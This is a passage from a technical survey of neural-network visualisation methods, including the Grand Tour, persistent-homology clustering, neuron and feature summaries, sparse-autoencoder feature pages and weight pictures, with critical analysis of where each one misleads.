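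Specialists disagree about whether t-SNE is suitable for spotting outliers. Jeon and colleagues list it as suitable, citing a user study. Bergam and colleagues call it the wrong tool. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, it mixed most of the 50 frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. The two groups may have different kinds of outlier in mind. A point that lies away from its own class can still show up among points of another class, as misclassified digits did in Rauber and colleagues' plots. But a point far from everything still has nearest neighbours, and t-SNE places it near them.

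Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* that, for a typical pattern of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and all other points far away grows at least as fast as log n. With enough points, no algorithm can preserve such a pattern in two dimensions.

### The Grand Tour

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, blame many misleading plots on the lack of a map that exists independently of the data. In t-SNE and UMAP, each point's position depends on all the other points, so changing some of the data can move everything. A linear projection stays fixed while the data change, so any movement on the screen comes from the network.

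Choosing which linear projection to use is difficult. The *Grand Tour*, which Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985, avoids the choice by rotating the points smoothly in their full n-dimensional space, starting in a random direction, and drawing only the first two coordinates at each moment. Given enough time, the animation comes arbitrarily close to every possible two-dimensional view. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applied it to classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), recording activations throughout 99 epochs of training.

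The last layer of each classifier applies a *softmax*, which turns ten scores into ten positive numbers p₁ to p₁₀ that add up to 1, one for each class. An example's position on the screen is then

p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p₁₀a₁₀

where each a is a point on the screen, given by one row of the rotation matrix cut down to its first two columns. An example that the network assigns to class 3 with complete confidence lands exactly on a₃. One that it splits evenly between classes 3 and 5 lands halfway between a₃ and a₅. The tool draws these ten points as handles, and the user can drag them to build a view that separates particular classes.

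The two columns of the rotation matrix used for the projection each have length 1, so the squared distances of the ten handles from the centre must add up to 2. Handles spread evenly around a circle are each about 0.45 from the centre. A user who wants the largest possible triangle for three classes can put those handles 0.82 from the centre, but the other seven must then sit exactly at the centre. A confident example of any of those seven classes then lands on the same spot as an example split equally among the three corners. Colour and rotating the view both help to tell them apart.

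PCA would work poorly here. If a ten-class classifier is always right and the classes are equally common, its softmax outputs vary equally in nine directions. PCA's first two axes then account for 2/9 of the variance, about 22%, the same as any other two of the nine.

### Watching a network learn

At the start of training, all the examples sat near the centre of the softmax space, because the untrained networks gave every class about the same probability. They then moved towards the corners. For the handwritten digits, most classes separated early, but the 1s stayed behind until epoch 14 and the 7s until epoch 21, when each group moved abruptly to its corner. Li and colleagues found these abrupt moves hard to see with t-SNE or UMAP, because all the points shifted between epochs, even those whose activations had barely changed.

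The ordinary loss curve flattened around both epochs and then dropped again. Plotting a separate loss curve for each digit shows which classes were responsible, and is simpler than an animation. The Grand Tour is more useful to someone who has not yet thought of separating the classes.

For the clothing images, the tour showed whether the network confused classes in pairs or in threes, which a list of error rates would easily miss. With sandals, sneakers and ankle boots at the corners of a triangle, most of the trained network's uncertain examples lay along two edges, between sandals and sneakers or between sneakers and ankle boots. Few lay between sandals and ankle boots, and the middle was nearly empty, so these confusions were two-way. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled their triangle, which means the network was often unsure among all three. Earlier in training, at epochs 5 and 10, the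 shoes had also shown three-way confusion. UMAP put the three kinds of shoe in separate places but could not distinguish two-way from three-way confusion, because its distances don't correspond to probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, the training images mostly settled into their correct corners while the test images kept swinging back and forth, and by epoch 99 the two plots looked clearly different. The network had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training images in ways that didn't carry over to new ones. For the handwritten digits, the training and test images followed much the same paths and settled after about 50 epochs.

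### Lining up successive layers

Comparing a layer with the next is harder, because the same screen position means different things in each. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer of two units that negates both activations:

A = [−1, 0; 0, −1], so xA = −x

The obvious animation of this layer, which slides each point in a straight line from x to −x, shows the data collapsing and re-emerging upside down, although the layer only rotates the picture by 180 degrees. At time t, between 0 and 1, each point is at (1 − t)x + t(−x) = (1 − 2t)x, so the whole dataset is at the origin when t = 1/2.

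The remedy is the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection):

A = U S Vᵀ

S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Applying the layer to a row x gives xA = xUSVᵀ. Now rotate the view of the second layer by V. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

(xA)V = xUS

and if the tool shows the first layer as xU instead of x, the only difference between the two views is the stretch S. Starting from rotated views costs nothing, because a Grand Tour rotates each layer through every angle anyway. For the negating layer, U can be −1 times the identity, with S and V both equal to the identity. Then xU and xUS are both −x, and nothing on the screen moves.

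In the XOR network, all four weights into the hidden layer are 1, and the decomposition gives stretches of 2 and 0. In the rotated view, the first coordinate is (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the second is (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The layer doubles the first and flattens the second to zero, so the square of four inputs becomes a line, with (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the same point. Position along the line depends only on how many inputs are 1. The biases then shift the points, and ReLU bends the line.

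Li and colleagues justify hiding the rotations by arguing that they matter much less than the stretches and the nonlinear steps. That holds for the linear step on its own, but ReLU clips values along the original axes, so a rotation can change which examples ReLU sets to zero. If a ReLU followed the negating layer, every positive activation would become zero. With the alignment, a viewer would see no movement at the negating layer and a large movement at the ReLU, and might attribute the whole change to ReLU.

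With the layers lined up, Li and colleagues could follow a group backwards from the output. In the clothing network, the three kinds of shoe had already separated from everything else by layer 5.

They also made small changes to 89 images of the digit 8 until the network classified them as 0s. On the softmax plot, the altered images moved from the corner for 8 to the corner for 0, where they looked like any other 0 classified with confidence. Some passed near the centre on the way, and these tended to be noisier. Just before the softmax, the altered images were easy to spot because they stayed close to the boundary between the two classes and formed a flat sheet away from the genuine 0s. The softmax squeezes large differences in score into probabilities close to 1, which hides how marginal these classifications are.

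### Wide layers, branches and transformers

The Grand Tour works much better with ten classes than with 1,000 units. A random two-dimensional projection of n coordinates keeps, on average, 2/n of the squared distance between two points, which is 20% for ten coordinates and 0.2% for 1,000. Enlarging the picture restores its size, but a difference in a few coordinates is still hidden by the variation in all the others, and dragging 1,000 handles is impractical. Li and colleagues propose using a nonlinear method to reduce a wide layer to a moderate number of dimensions and then touring those, though this would bring back some of the distortion they wanted to avoid.

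The alignment also assumes that each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so that one matrix connects the two. Networks with branches break this assumption, and Li and colleagues leave them to future work. A convolutional layer fits because it is linear, but Li and colleagues had to write out its very large matrix in full. There are faster ways to decompose such a matrix.

Transformers have wide layers and add each layer's output to a shared residual stream. Attention also mixes the rows by amounts that depend on the input, so no fixed matrix A describes it. But the residual stream has the same coordinates at every depth, so a tool can apply a single linear projection throughout without any alignment.

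In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded activations at six places in each block of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B as they read passages from old books, and projected them with PCA and UMAP. In the middle layers, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupied clearly separate regions. GPT-2's position vectors, which mark where each token stands in the text, formed a helix. These plots show where the components write in the stream, but not what the written information does.

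The first token of each passage had activations so much larger than the rest that they could squash all the other points in a plot together. Scaling every activation vector to the same length avoids this but hides real differences in size. To show more than two dimensions, Ning and colleagues kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs side by side, whereas a Grand Tour would animate the rotation between them.

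### Finding the clusters before drawing them

A tool can also look for clusters in the full activations and use the projection only for layout. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) does this with *persistent homology*, which measures the shape of data at every scale. Each example starts as its own cluster. As a distance threshold ε rises from zero, the program links any two examples closer than ε, so clusters merge until only one is left. A cluster that stays separate over a wide range of ε is more convincing than one that merges immediately.

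In the earlier example of two groups, each group forms at ε = 1 and the two merge at ε = 3. Adding 99 to the squared distances raises these values to 10 and about 10.4, so the procedure distinguishes two datasets that t-SNE draws identically. By default, HOLE compares the angles between rows of activations, but it can also use ordinary distances. It draws the examples with PCA and outlines the clusters it found in the full space, so the outlines of separate clusters may overlap on the screen.

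Athreya and Rosen applied HOLE to a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy, using 20 test images from each of the ten classes. Their main measure, homogeneity, is the share of images that belong to the largest piece of their class. It stayed near 0.05, the lowest possible value, through the early and middle layers, so every image was more or less on its own. It then jumped to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11.

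The jump may be less sudden than it looks. HOLE chooses ε by maximising 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity, where purity is the share of images whose class is the most common one in their cluster. If each of the 200 images is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, for a score of 0.715. A layer with real but imperfect clusters, at 0.7 on both measures, would score only 0.70, so HOLE would report 200 single-image clusters instead. A gradual improvement across the layers could therefore appear as a sharp step at the first layer where the real clusters score above 0.715. Choosing ε this way also requires correct labels, which someone exploring the data may not have.

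HOLE can detect changes that have little effect on accuracy. When Athreya and Rosen stored the network's weights at lower precision to save memory, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 at layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 at layer 11. The drop at layer 11 amounts to about ten images in a sample of 200. They also report damage to the clusters of a convolutional network whose accuracy did not change.

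Linking by nearest distance can chain two groups together through a few examples lying between them, while most of their members are still far apart. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that their method builds essentially the same tree of mergers as *single-linkage clustering*, an older technique known for this fault. This fault did little harm in their vision transformer. With ten classes, they found nine or ten clusters at layer 11 in each of ten image samples, after filtering out very small clusters.

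## Summarising one unit over many examples

A projection combines all of a layer's units, so it can show which examples the layer groups but not what any one unit responds to. That information is in the unit's activation column. On a real dataset the column can have millions of entries, so a tool has to reduce it to a few examples, a chart, averages or a written label. All of these leave out most of the column, and the choice of what to leave out can change what the unit seems to mean.

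### One column, several summaries

A unit in a language model produces one activation per token, so tools often record only its highest activation in each text. Suppose the following column lists these maximums for ten short texts.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| The court upheld the appeal | 9 |
| A court in Madrid fined the bank | 8 |
| The court heard three witnesses | 8 |
| She served from the back of the court | 4 |
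| Rain flooded the tennis court | 3 |
| Children played in the courtyard | 2 |
| He courted her for a year | 1 |
| The lawyer read the contract | 0 |
| The jury went home early | 0 |
| It snowed all night | 0 |

The most common summary is a list of *top-activating examples*. The unit here seems to detect the letters "court", with a preference for the legal sense. In the full column, it also responds, more weakly, to tennis courts, a courtyard and a courtship, but it does not respond to the lawyer or the jury. The top three examples are all about courts of law, so a viewer who saw only those would probably conclude that the unit detects legal proceedings.

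A histogram would show three texts at 0, four between 1 and 4, and three at 8 or 9. It would show that most of the texts that activate the unit are not among the top examples, but not what those other texts have in common. Samples from the whole range would show that. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking automatically written labels, sorts the examples that activate a unit into four groups by activation strength and takes five from each.

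Averages depend on which groups the user compares. The five legal texts average 5 and the other five average 2, which supports the idea that the unit responds to legal topics. But the seven texts containing "court" also average 5, and the remaining three average 0, so the word's spelling explains the unit's values better than the legal topic does. A user would discover this only if they thought to compare those groups.

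A language model usually writes the label, based on some of the examples. If it is given only the top three, it has no information about the tennis courts.

### Comparing groups of examples

Group averages are compact enough for a tool to show many units at once. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for Facebook's machine learning platform that uses them. The tool draws a grid with a column for each neuron and a row for each example or group of examples. Darker circles mean stronger activations. Users can define a group by its correct class, the model's prediction, a numerical condition such as age over 20, or a phrase in the text. They can also sort the neurons by their average activation for one group.

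Let S be a matrix with one row per example and one column per group, with a 1 where the example belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix product SᵀH sums each neuron's activations within each group, and dividing by the group sizes gives the averages. For the column above, with "legal" and "contains court" as the groups, the sums are 25 and 35, and dividing by 5 and 7 gives 5 for both. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the method suits very large datasets.

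Kahng and colleagues illustrate ActiVis with an imaginary user whose model sorts questions into six types. The model mistakes many questions about numbers for requests for descriptions, and many of these begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user adds a row for all questions that begin this way. She sees no clear pattern in it and suspects that the model has not learned to distinguish between kinds of "What is" question.

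A group's average activations alone can't show whether neurons distinguish between the examples in it. Suppose two neurons give (4, 0) for "What is" questions that ask for descriptions and (0, 4) for those that ask for numbers. If the two types are equally common, the "What is" row shows an average of (2, 2), even though the neurons separate them perfectly. A model that gave (2, 2) for every question would produce the same row. The user could distinguish the two cases by splitting the row by correct class.

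One researcher who helped design ActiVis asked for more detail than averages gave, so the designers tried adding each neuron's variance and distribution. Others who helped warned that these could also mislead, because they might miss patterns across many neurons, so the designers added a t-SNE plot of the examples beside the grid.

Three Facebook engineers and data scientists then tried ActiVis on their own models for an hour each. One found that some neurons never activated and that very different texts produced surprisingly similar activations. This participant decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues do not report whether the changes helped.

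*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) has a similar grid of neurons against classes. Clicking a class sorts the neurons by their activation for it, and a selector switches classes on or off throughout the tool. To make this fast, iNNspector saves every neuron's average activation for every class at intervals during training. But averaging by class hides any difference within a class, such as the one Rauber and colleagues found between dark and light house numbers, because each digit's average mixes both.

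Histograms are better at catching some mistakes in a network's construction. In one of Spinner and colleagues' examples, a developer is building a network that compresses and reconstructs images. A histogram shows that one layer outputs only positive numbers when it should also output negative ones, because the developer has accidentally put a ReLU there. The four people who tried this task in a user study instead found the ReLU by comparing the network's structure with that of a corrected version. They did not notice much improvement in the corrected version, perhaps because both versions produced blurry images.

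### Searching for concepts

Instead of waiting for a user to pick the right group, a tool can test every neuron against a long list of concepts. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, do this with a table that records whether each concept applies to each example. They call the strength of the association between a neuron's activation column and a concept's column its *saliency*. The measure is normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the activation gives no information about whether the concept applies and at most 1. *Selectivity* is the share of a neuron's total saliency that belongs to one concept:

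selectivity(neuron, concept) = saliency(neuron, concept) / sum of the neuron's saliencies for all concepts

How informative a unit's selectivity is depends on the list of concepts. Suppose, for simplicity, that we record only whether the "court" unit is on or off. It is on exactly when the text contains "court", so its saliency for "contains court" is 1. Its saliency for "legal text" is only about 0.04, so its selectivity for "contains court" is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. If "legal text" were the only concept on the list, the unit's selectivity for it would be 1, despite the very weak association. Adding a near-duplicate of "contains court" to the original list would cut the 0.96 roughly in half.

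ConceptTracer also calculates p-values. It repeatedly shuffles the concept labels among the examples, keeping each example's labels together, and counts how often the shuffled data give a saliency or selectivity at least as high as the real one. It then corrects for the number of neurons and concepts tested. A small p-value means that such a strong association would rarely arise if activations and concepts were unrelated, but it doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to represent the concept. For example, a neuron that tracks a patient's age would probably also be associated with heart disease.

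Knauer and colleagues tested ConceptTracer on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital's emergency department and had it predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care, either of these two outcomes, or admission. The concepts were 660 diagnosis codes at three levels of detail. They recorded 192 activations from each of 24 layers, or 4,608 "neurons" in all.

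At most 46 neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, were significantly salient and selective for a concept. One neuron in the earliest layer was associated with certain fluid and electrolyte disorders, and less strongly with the closely related diagnosis of volume depletion. Another, near the end of the network, was associated with circulatory disease in general. The strongest neuron-concept pairs came from early, middle and late layers. Two quicker search methods missed the most selective ones, which supports checking every pair.

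The low share is partly due to the strict test, which has to correct for up to three million pairs of neurons and concepts (4,608 neurons and 660 concepts), and the data for predicting deaths had only 352 training examples. But the network may also spread each concept over many neurons, so that no single neuron is strongly associated with it.

### From neurons to features

A layer can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is *superposition*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart:

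A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can check for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the results and applying ReLU. If only B is present, the totals for A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves 0, 1 and 0. Two neurons can therefore store three concepts without error if only one is present at a time. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each come out at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

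The second neuron's activation is 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C, so no single concept describes the neuron. A summary of its activation column would be confusing however well the tool presented it.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the separate directions. It is a second network, trained on the activations x of one layer:

f = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)
x̂ = fW₂ + b₂

The list f has many more entries than x. Each entry is the activation of one *feature*, and each row of W₂ is a feature's direction. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x, while a penalty on the size of f keeps most of the entries of f at zero. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues study turns 3,584 activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 into 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of such features are active at once.

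A *transcoder* has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. Features from both autoencoders and transcoders have activation columns, which tools can summarise in the same way as a neuron's.

Features come from a second round of training and have faults of their own. Two features may split one concept arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues, for example, show a pair that both respond to tokens beginning with "sta". The page for each such feature could look sensible on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that the choice of dataset biases which features the autoencoder finds. It adds that failing to find a clean feature for a concept does not prove that the model has no internal variable for it.

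### A feature page, part by part

No one can read the examples for every feature in a large model, so researchers publish automatically generated pages. The public website Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and similar directions. Its page for one feature in Gemma 2 has these parts:

| Part | Content for this feature | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | "dashboard"; "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" | Language models' reading of the evidence |
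| Positive logits | Next tokens that the feature promotes, led by "Dashboard" at 2.17 | Weights |
| Negative logits | Next tokens that it suppresses, none beyond −0.36 | Weights |
| Density | Active on 0.003% of tokens | Dataset |
| Top activations | Excerpts with the activating tokens shaded | Dataset |
| Test box | The feature's activation on any text the user types | The user's text |

According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, users can also vote on labels, write their own, comment and collect features in lists.

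The *logits* are scores for possible next tokens. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's last matrix gives the feature's direct effect on each score. This calculation requires no examples, but it leaves out any effect the feature has through later layers. For the dashboard feature, the logits match the labels.

A feature's label and the tokens it promotes don't always agree. One feature in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, has the label "references to coffee and its cultural significance", but it promotes "tea" almost as strongly as "coffee", at 0.25 against 0.27. Another feature's label refers to specific people and their relationships, but the tokens it promotes include "FY", "200" and "188", none by more than 0.07. That label may still be right, since the feature could act mainly through later layers, but the logits don't support it.

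The dashboard page used a dataset of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the density comes from the same sample, the feature was active on about 94 of those tokens.

The language model that writes the label may be given even less information. One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods gives it the most strongly activating tokens, 24 tokens of text around each and the ten highest logits. On that page, the published label is a long passage of the labelling model's working notes instead of an answer. The label for a GPT-2 feature is just a statement that the neuron does not activate on any of the text.

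Some labels also have a score, based on how well a language model can use the label to predict when the unit is active. The score depends on the test examples. Suppose the "court" unit has the label "legal proceedings", and the language model predicts that the unit is active on the five legal texts and inactive on the rest. It is right about only four of the ten. But if the test used the top three texts and three unrelated ones, such as the one about snow, it would be right about all six.

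Kim and colleagues therefore compare labels from three language models and score each label in three ways. In one test, a language model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature, and in another it picks out the exact tokens. A label that passes the first test but fails the second probably has the right topic but misses a pattern in the wording. Agreement between labels is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the labelling models may share biases.

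### One neuron, several meanings

A unit's apparent meaning also depends on which texts are in the dataset. If the legal texts were missing from the earlier table, the top examples would be about tennis, although nothing in the network would have changed.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and recorded 768 final-layer activations for each sentence. These are the themes of the top sentences they quote for neuron 221:

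| Dataset | Theme of the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | The meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Events, introduced by a date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket |

A user with only one of these datasets would have seen a clear, consistent theme. Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

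Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all 768 activations. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 cases, about the same rate as for neurons. A clear theme among a unit's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that unit to represent the theme.

Their explanation is partly geometric. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. Within each dataset, the sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, but they will differ from one dataset to another. Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, who differed greatly in how often they found one.

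The 768 activations are BERT's output at one token, much like a row of the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect individual coordinates to have a meaning. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked pairs of neurons and common words. For 1.9% of the pairs, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose in all four datasets. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

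Feature pages rarely allow this comparison, because each normally uses one dataset. Different pages also use different datasets. The dashboard page uses the Pile, a general collection of text, while a page for the newer Gemma 3 uses about 122 million tokens of chatbot conversations. A difference between two such pages may therefore come from the models or from the text.

### Do features have steadier meanings?

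Sparse autoencoders should find directions that are more meaningful than BERT's coordinates. Recent tests suggest that they often do, but with exceptions that a page of top examples would not show. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Llama 3.1 features from Neuronpedia on text they chose themselves. One coffee feature worked well. It responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee, and also responded to coffee in German and Japanese.

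Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently responds to the letters "coff", much as the invented unit responds to "court". A third, labelled as referring to hazards or influential experiences, responded to the word "exposure" even in a sentence about photography. Ronge and colleagues picked these cases as warnings, so they don't show how common such errors are.

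A feature can also fail to activate on texts that match its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took 15 examples that activated a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated it. They did not use the feature's label, so a bad label could not affect the result.

The tested features came from an autoencoder with about a million features. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of these responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor quality in the new texts did not explain these failures. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

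The 6% figure leaves out 79% of the features that Tian and colleagues sampled. They excluded features that were too rare to provide 15 examples and features that often stopped responding when an example was shortened.

They also found that autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that a narrow feature can activate in place of a broad one. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature does. The top examples for the mathematics feature would still all be about mathematics, so its page would not show that the feature misses some mathematical texts.

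### A model that knows only Python

In 2026 Neuronpedia published pages for a weight-sparse transformer, a model in which most of the weights are zero, that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that ordinary Python code had comments, variable names and other text with words that were not in the model's training data, and the top examples made no sense. After they removed or replaced the unfamiliar text, the pages became easier to interpret.

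The usual automatic labels were no help. Some, such as "snippets of code", applied to everything in the dataset. Lin and colleagues got more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable", by using a labelling method written for Python.

Negative activations were also meaningful in this model, so the pages show and separately label both ends of each activation column. One neuron activated most negatively on Python's built-in function `sorted` and most positively on the keyword `for`. A list of top examples would have shown only the `for` examples.

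Lin and colleagues caution that they have not fully validated this work. Simplifying the code changed only the rows of the activation columns, not the network, so the readable pages describe how each neuron behaves on code that resembles its training data. The confusing pages were better evidence of how neurons react to unfamiliar words, which anyone who wants to run the model on ordinary programs also needs to know.

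## Drawing the weights of a large network

Drawing a network's weights does not require choosing any examples. But a large network has too many weights to look at, and a weight means little to a viewer who doesn't know what it connects.

### Weights that connect to pixels

First-layer weights are easy to draw because each one belongs to an input with an obvious position. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, trains a network with 40 hidden units on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, so each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights. The program draws each unit's weights as a small grey image, with every weight at its pixel's position and higher values in lighter shades. All the images share one scale, so viewers can compare units.

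According to scikit-learn, an image without structure may mean that the network never used some of the weights, and very large weights may mean that the learning rate was too high or the regularisation too weak. In digit images, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so their activation columns are all zeros and their weights can't affect the loss. These weights stay close to their random starting values and produce speckle unrelated to what the unit detects. Short training also leaves speckle, but a speckled image doesn't imply a bad classifier. The example network classifies 95% of the test images correctly after only eight passes through the data.

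A second-layer unit receives its inputs from the 40 hidden units, which have no natural positions. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe two changes that never affect what a ReLU network computes. One is to reorder the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, as in the earlier rescaling of the XOR network. The order of the rows in a heat map of hidden weights is therefore arbitrary, and the brightness of each row is partly arbitrary. Reordering works with any function f, but rescaling works only if multiplying the input of f by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026),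 which is true of ReLU but not of the sigmoid.

Convolutional networks keep some of the arrangement, because each filter produces a grid of activations, called a *channel*, with one for each position in the image. A unit with a 5-by-5 filter reads a 5-by-5 patch of every channel in the previous layer. In the first layer those channels are red, green and blue, so the filter is a tiny colour picture. If the previous layer has 256 channels, the filter has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 weights. Each of its 25 positions then has 256 weights, too many for one pixel, which can show only three numbers.

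### Three colours for hundreds of channels

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues reduce the 256 numbers to three with *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF). This method approximates each row of a table as a mixture of a few fixed patterns, and it can add patterns but not subtract them. Suppose a unit's filter has three positions, one above another, and reads four channels:

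| Position | Window A | Window B | Wheel A | Wheel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two patterns, (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), reproduce the whole table. The top row is twice the first pattern, the middle row is the sum of the two patterns, and the bottom row is three times the second. If a tool draws the first pattern in red and the second in green, the filter appears as a strip that changes from red at the top to green at the bottom. With three patterns, each can have its own colour channel on the screen. Ordinary NMF requires a table without negative numbers, but weights can be negative, so Voss and colleagues use what they call a one-sided version.

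The strip shows that the unit responds when one group of channels is active above another, but not that the groups represent windows and wheels. Voss and colleagues recommend these pictures as a quick check that units are learning something with spatial structure. The pictures also let readers view a whole layer at once, which revealed an unexpected pattern.

### Horizontal bands

Ludwig Schubert noticed that in the last convolutional layer of several image classifiers, the picture of nearly every unit's weights consisted of horizontal stripes, which looked like a bug. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Weight Banding* by rotating all the training images by 90 degrees and retraining a simplified network. The stripes came out vertical, so they come from something in the photographs, where up and down matter more than left and right.

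The bands probably arise because of *global average pooling*, a step near the end of many image classifiers that replaces each channel with its average over the whole image. Averaging discards position, but a unit that responds to windows above wheels has already encoded a vertical arrangement in its activation, and the average keeps some of that information. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the bands are a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise lose.

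When Petrov and colleagues removed the pooling step from their simplified network, the bands disappeared. This also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights, one set for each of the 7 × 7 positions, and the network overfitted, so pooling was not the only difference between the two networks. In another version, they averaged only along each row, which let the final layer distinguish top from bottom. The bands disappeared from the last convolutional layer but, to the researchers' surprise, appeared in the one before it.

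They then retrained three standard classifiers. Rotating the images changed the bands in all of them. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. AlexNet, an older classifier without global average pooling, has no bands. The evidence that the bands reflect the images is stronger than the evidence about what the bands do.

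### Labelling both ends of a weight

The weights between two channels form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. Voss and colleagues put a picture at each end of the grid to show what the sending and receiving units respond to. They make the pictures by *feature visualisation*, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to increase a unit's activation. They compare the pictures to the variable names that someone taking apart a compiled program has to invent before its instructions make sense.

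Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used such grids in *Zoom In* to study InceptionV1, a classifier trained on photographs. Some of its units detect curves at a particular angle. An early curve detector connects to a later one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. The positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The later unit apparently responds to short pieces of curve, each at the right place along a longer one. The connections from early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same places.

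The pattern in a single grid could be a coincidence, so it helps to draw many grids at the same size, an arrangement called *small multiples*. If the rows are the early curve detectors and the columns are the later ones, the band of positive weights rotates with the preferred angle of the later unit. The network learned each of these weights separately, so such a regular table is very unlikely to arise by chance.

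In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the interpretation by building their own curve detectors, setting the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The handmade units responded to artificial curves in approximately the same way as the real ones across a range of angles and radii, so the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. The test on artificial curves doesn't show what the many small weights left out of the handmade version do on photographs, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of those weights.

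A tool can also divide the filter by position instead of by channel. At each position, the unit has a list of weights, one for each incoming channel. Feature visualisation can produce a picture of what that whole list responds to, and the pictures for all the positions form a grid. For one InceptionV1 unit that detects cars, the upper part of the grid shows windows and the lower part shows wheels. This finding is useful because it leads to the prediction that the unit should respond less to an upside-down car.

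Voss and colleagues warn that this kind of grid can't represent a position that responds to several very different things, as happens in units with several meanings. Such units are common. Olah and colleagues found that, in the layer after the car detector, the car signal is spread across units that mostly detect dogs, an example of superposition. They also point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections between concepts.

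### Skipping a layer

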